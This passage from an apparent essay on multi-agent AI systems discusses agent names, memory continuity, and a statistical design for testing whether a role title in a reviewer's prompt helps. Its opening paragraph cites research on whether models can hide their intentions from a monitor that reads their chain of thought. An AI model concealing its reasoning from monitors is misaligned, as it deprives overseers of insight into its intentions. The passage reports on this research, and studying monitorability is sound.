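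Stated reasoning can still be useful. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) point out that a model sometimes can't solve a task without writing out its steps. The written steps are then part of the computation, and models found it hard to hide their intentions from a second model that read the steps.

A reviewer's comment can also be useful regardless of what produced it. If the reviewer comments that line 40 fails when a customer has no orders, the developer can check by running the program for such a customer.

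### Whether the same agent comes back

In EntCollabBench, each agent has its own memory while a task lasts, and the harness condenses that memory into a summary once it reaches 50,000 tokens. The harness starts every task with fresh copies of the databases and destroys those copies afterwards. But the knowledge-base specialist has an email address and the name Priya Nair, which suggests someone who will remember yesterday's corrections.

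Cuadron and Gupta ran chains of programming requests in which each request opened a new conversation. The agent could see the code from earlier requests, but not how it had been written or which parts were doubtful. Agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overlooked mistakes they had made in the same conversation. But mistakes usually stayed in the code, and in later requests agents got only 14% to 33% of the failed tests to pass.

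A harness can give an agent real continuity by saving its instructions, notes and unfinished work, as Gas Town does. A developer can then check whether the agent's memory file contains a correction. But an agent may keep its name when its model changes. Gas Town's agents kept their titles when Yegge moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but by Yegge's account they behaved very differently after the move. Anyone who relies on an agent's track record should therefore log the model version next to the agent's name.

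### The case for role names

A meaningless name like McDermott's G0034 is useful for testing a programmer's beliefs, but descriptive names make a system easier to work with. In EntCollabBench, an agent hands over work by calling a tool such as `ask_hr_service_specialist_by_http`, so anyone who reads the log can see where the work went. If the 11 agents had names like G0034, it would have been harder to notice that many failures began with a missing handoff.

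*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of systems that record their own reasoning, notes that human-like names may also have precise technical definitions. It also reports an argument for modelling these systems on human psychology. Since people will treat them like humans anyway, the argument goes, a human-like design would make their behaviour easier to predict and control.

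A job title also reminds a designer of questions that any organisation has to settle about a job. Xian and colleagues point out that an organisation's structure defines who is responsible for what and lets managers control how work is divided. They add that a provider's design decisions affect who is liable when an agent system fails, and that designers often think less about liability than about performance.

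The designer of the spreadsheet team's reviewer would have to decide its scope, authority and accountability. Its scope might be the changed files and the specification. It might have the authority to block a release but not to edit code. A named developer would be accountable for the release, since the agent can't be. The harness can enforce the scope and authority, and record who is accountable. "Reviewer" is then short for a definition that people can look up, and McDermott's objection no longer applies to it.

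This defence is strongest for names in code and logs. When the same names appear on a screen, they may lead some people to check less carefully, as managers whose companies list agents on a chart did with ALEX-3. The defence also doesn't justify putting the title in the model's prompt. Whether it belongs there depends on how it affects the output, which a developer can measure.

### Testing a title

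To test the effect of the words "meticulous code reviewer", the developer needs a set of code changes, half with a known fault and half without. The reviewer is right if it rejects a faulty change or approves a sound one. Without the sound changes, a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test has four conditions, which differ only in the opening sentence.

| Condition | Opening sentence |
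|---|---|
| Original | You are a meticulous code reviewer. |
| Title removed | None |
| Title swapped | You are a meticulous landscape gardener. |
| Neutral text | This message was sent last Tuesday. |

Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to check each numbered requirement, the tools, the model version and the settings. The developer should check the printed prompts, as with any no-role baseline, and make sure the two replacement sentences have about as many tokens as the original.

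If the original beats all three alternatives, the title probably helps because of the role it names. If the gardener does just as well, the useful word may be "meticulous", which the developer can test separately. If the sentence about Tuesday also does as well, the gain comes from adding text, regardless of its meaning.

Each condition needs many runs. Suppose the reviewer is right half the time, close to the 53% that Cuadron and Gupta measured, and the developer wants to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs in each condition is

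$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_1 + z_2)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ the difference to detect. Setting $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5% when the title makes no difference, and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Therefore

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

Four conditions would need about 6,280 runs. Comparing the original with three alternatives also raises the risk of a false alarm. Correcting for this replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and raises the number to about 2,090 runs per condition. Larger effects need far fewer runs, because $n$ is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Before the correction, about 390 runs per condition are enough to detect a change of 10 points. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed only about 114 observations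 to tell a win rate of 65% from the 50% expected by chance, even with a 90% chance of detection.

The runs should cover many different code changes. Song had 90 review sessions per condition but only 30 programs and documents, so the main statistical tests used 30 averages. Reviewing the same 30 changes 50 times each would give 1,500 runs, but they would mostly show how the title affects those 30 changes.

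Using the same changes in every condition can save a lot of work, because each change then serves as its own comparison. Suppose the reviewer is right under one prompt and wrong under the other for 20% of changes. The developer then needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.20 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 620$$

changes, each reviewed once with the title and once without it. The 20% is a guess, which a pilot of 100 changes can replace with a measurement.

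The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, since titles have had different effects even on models from the same family. With 1,570 independent runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points either way, so a developer who measures no difference can delete the title with little risk of losing more than that.
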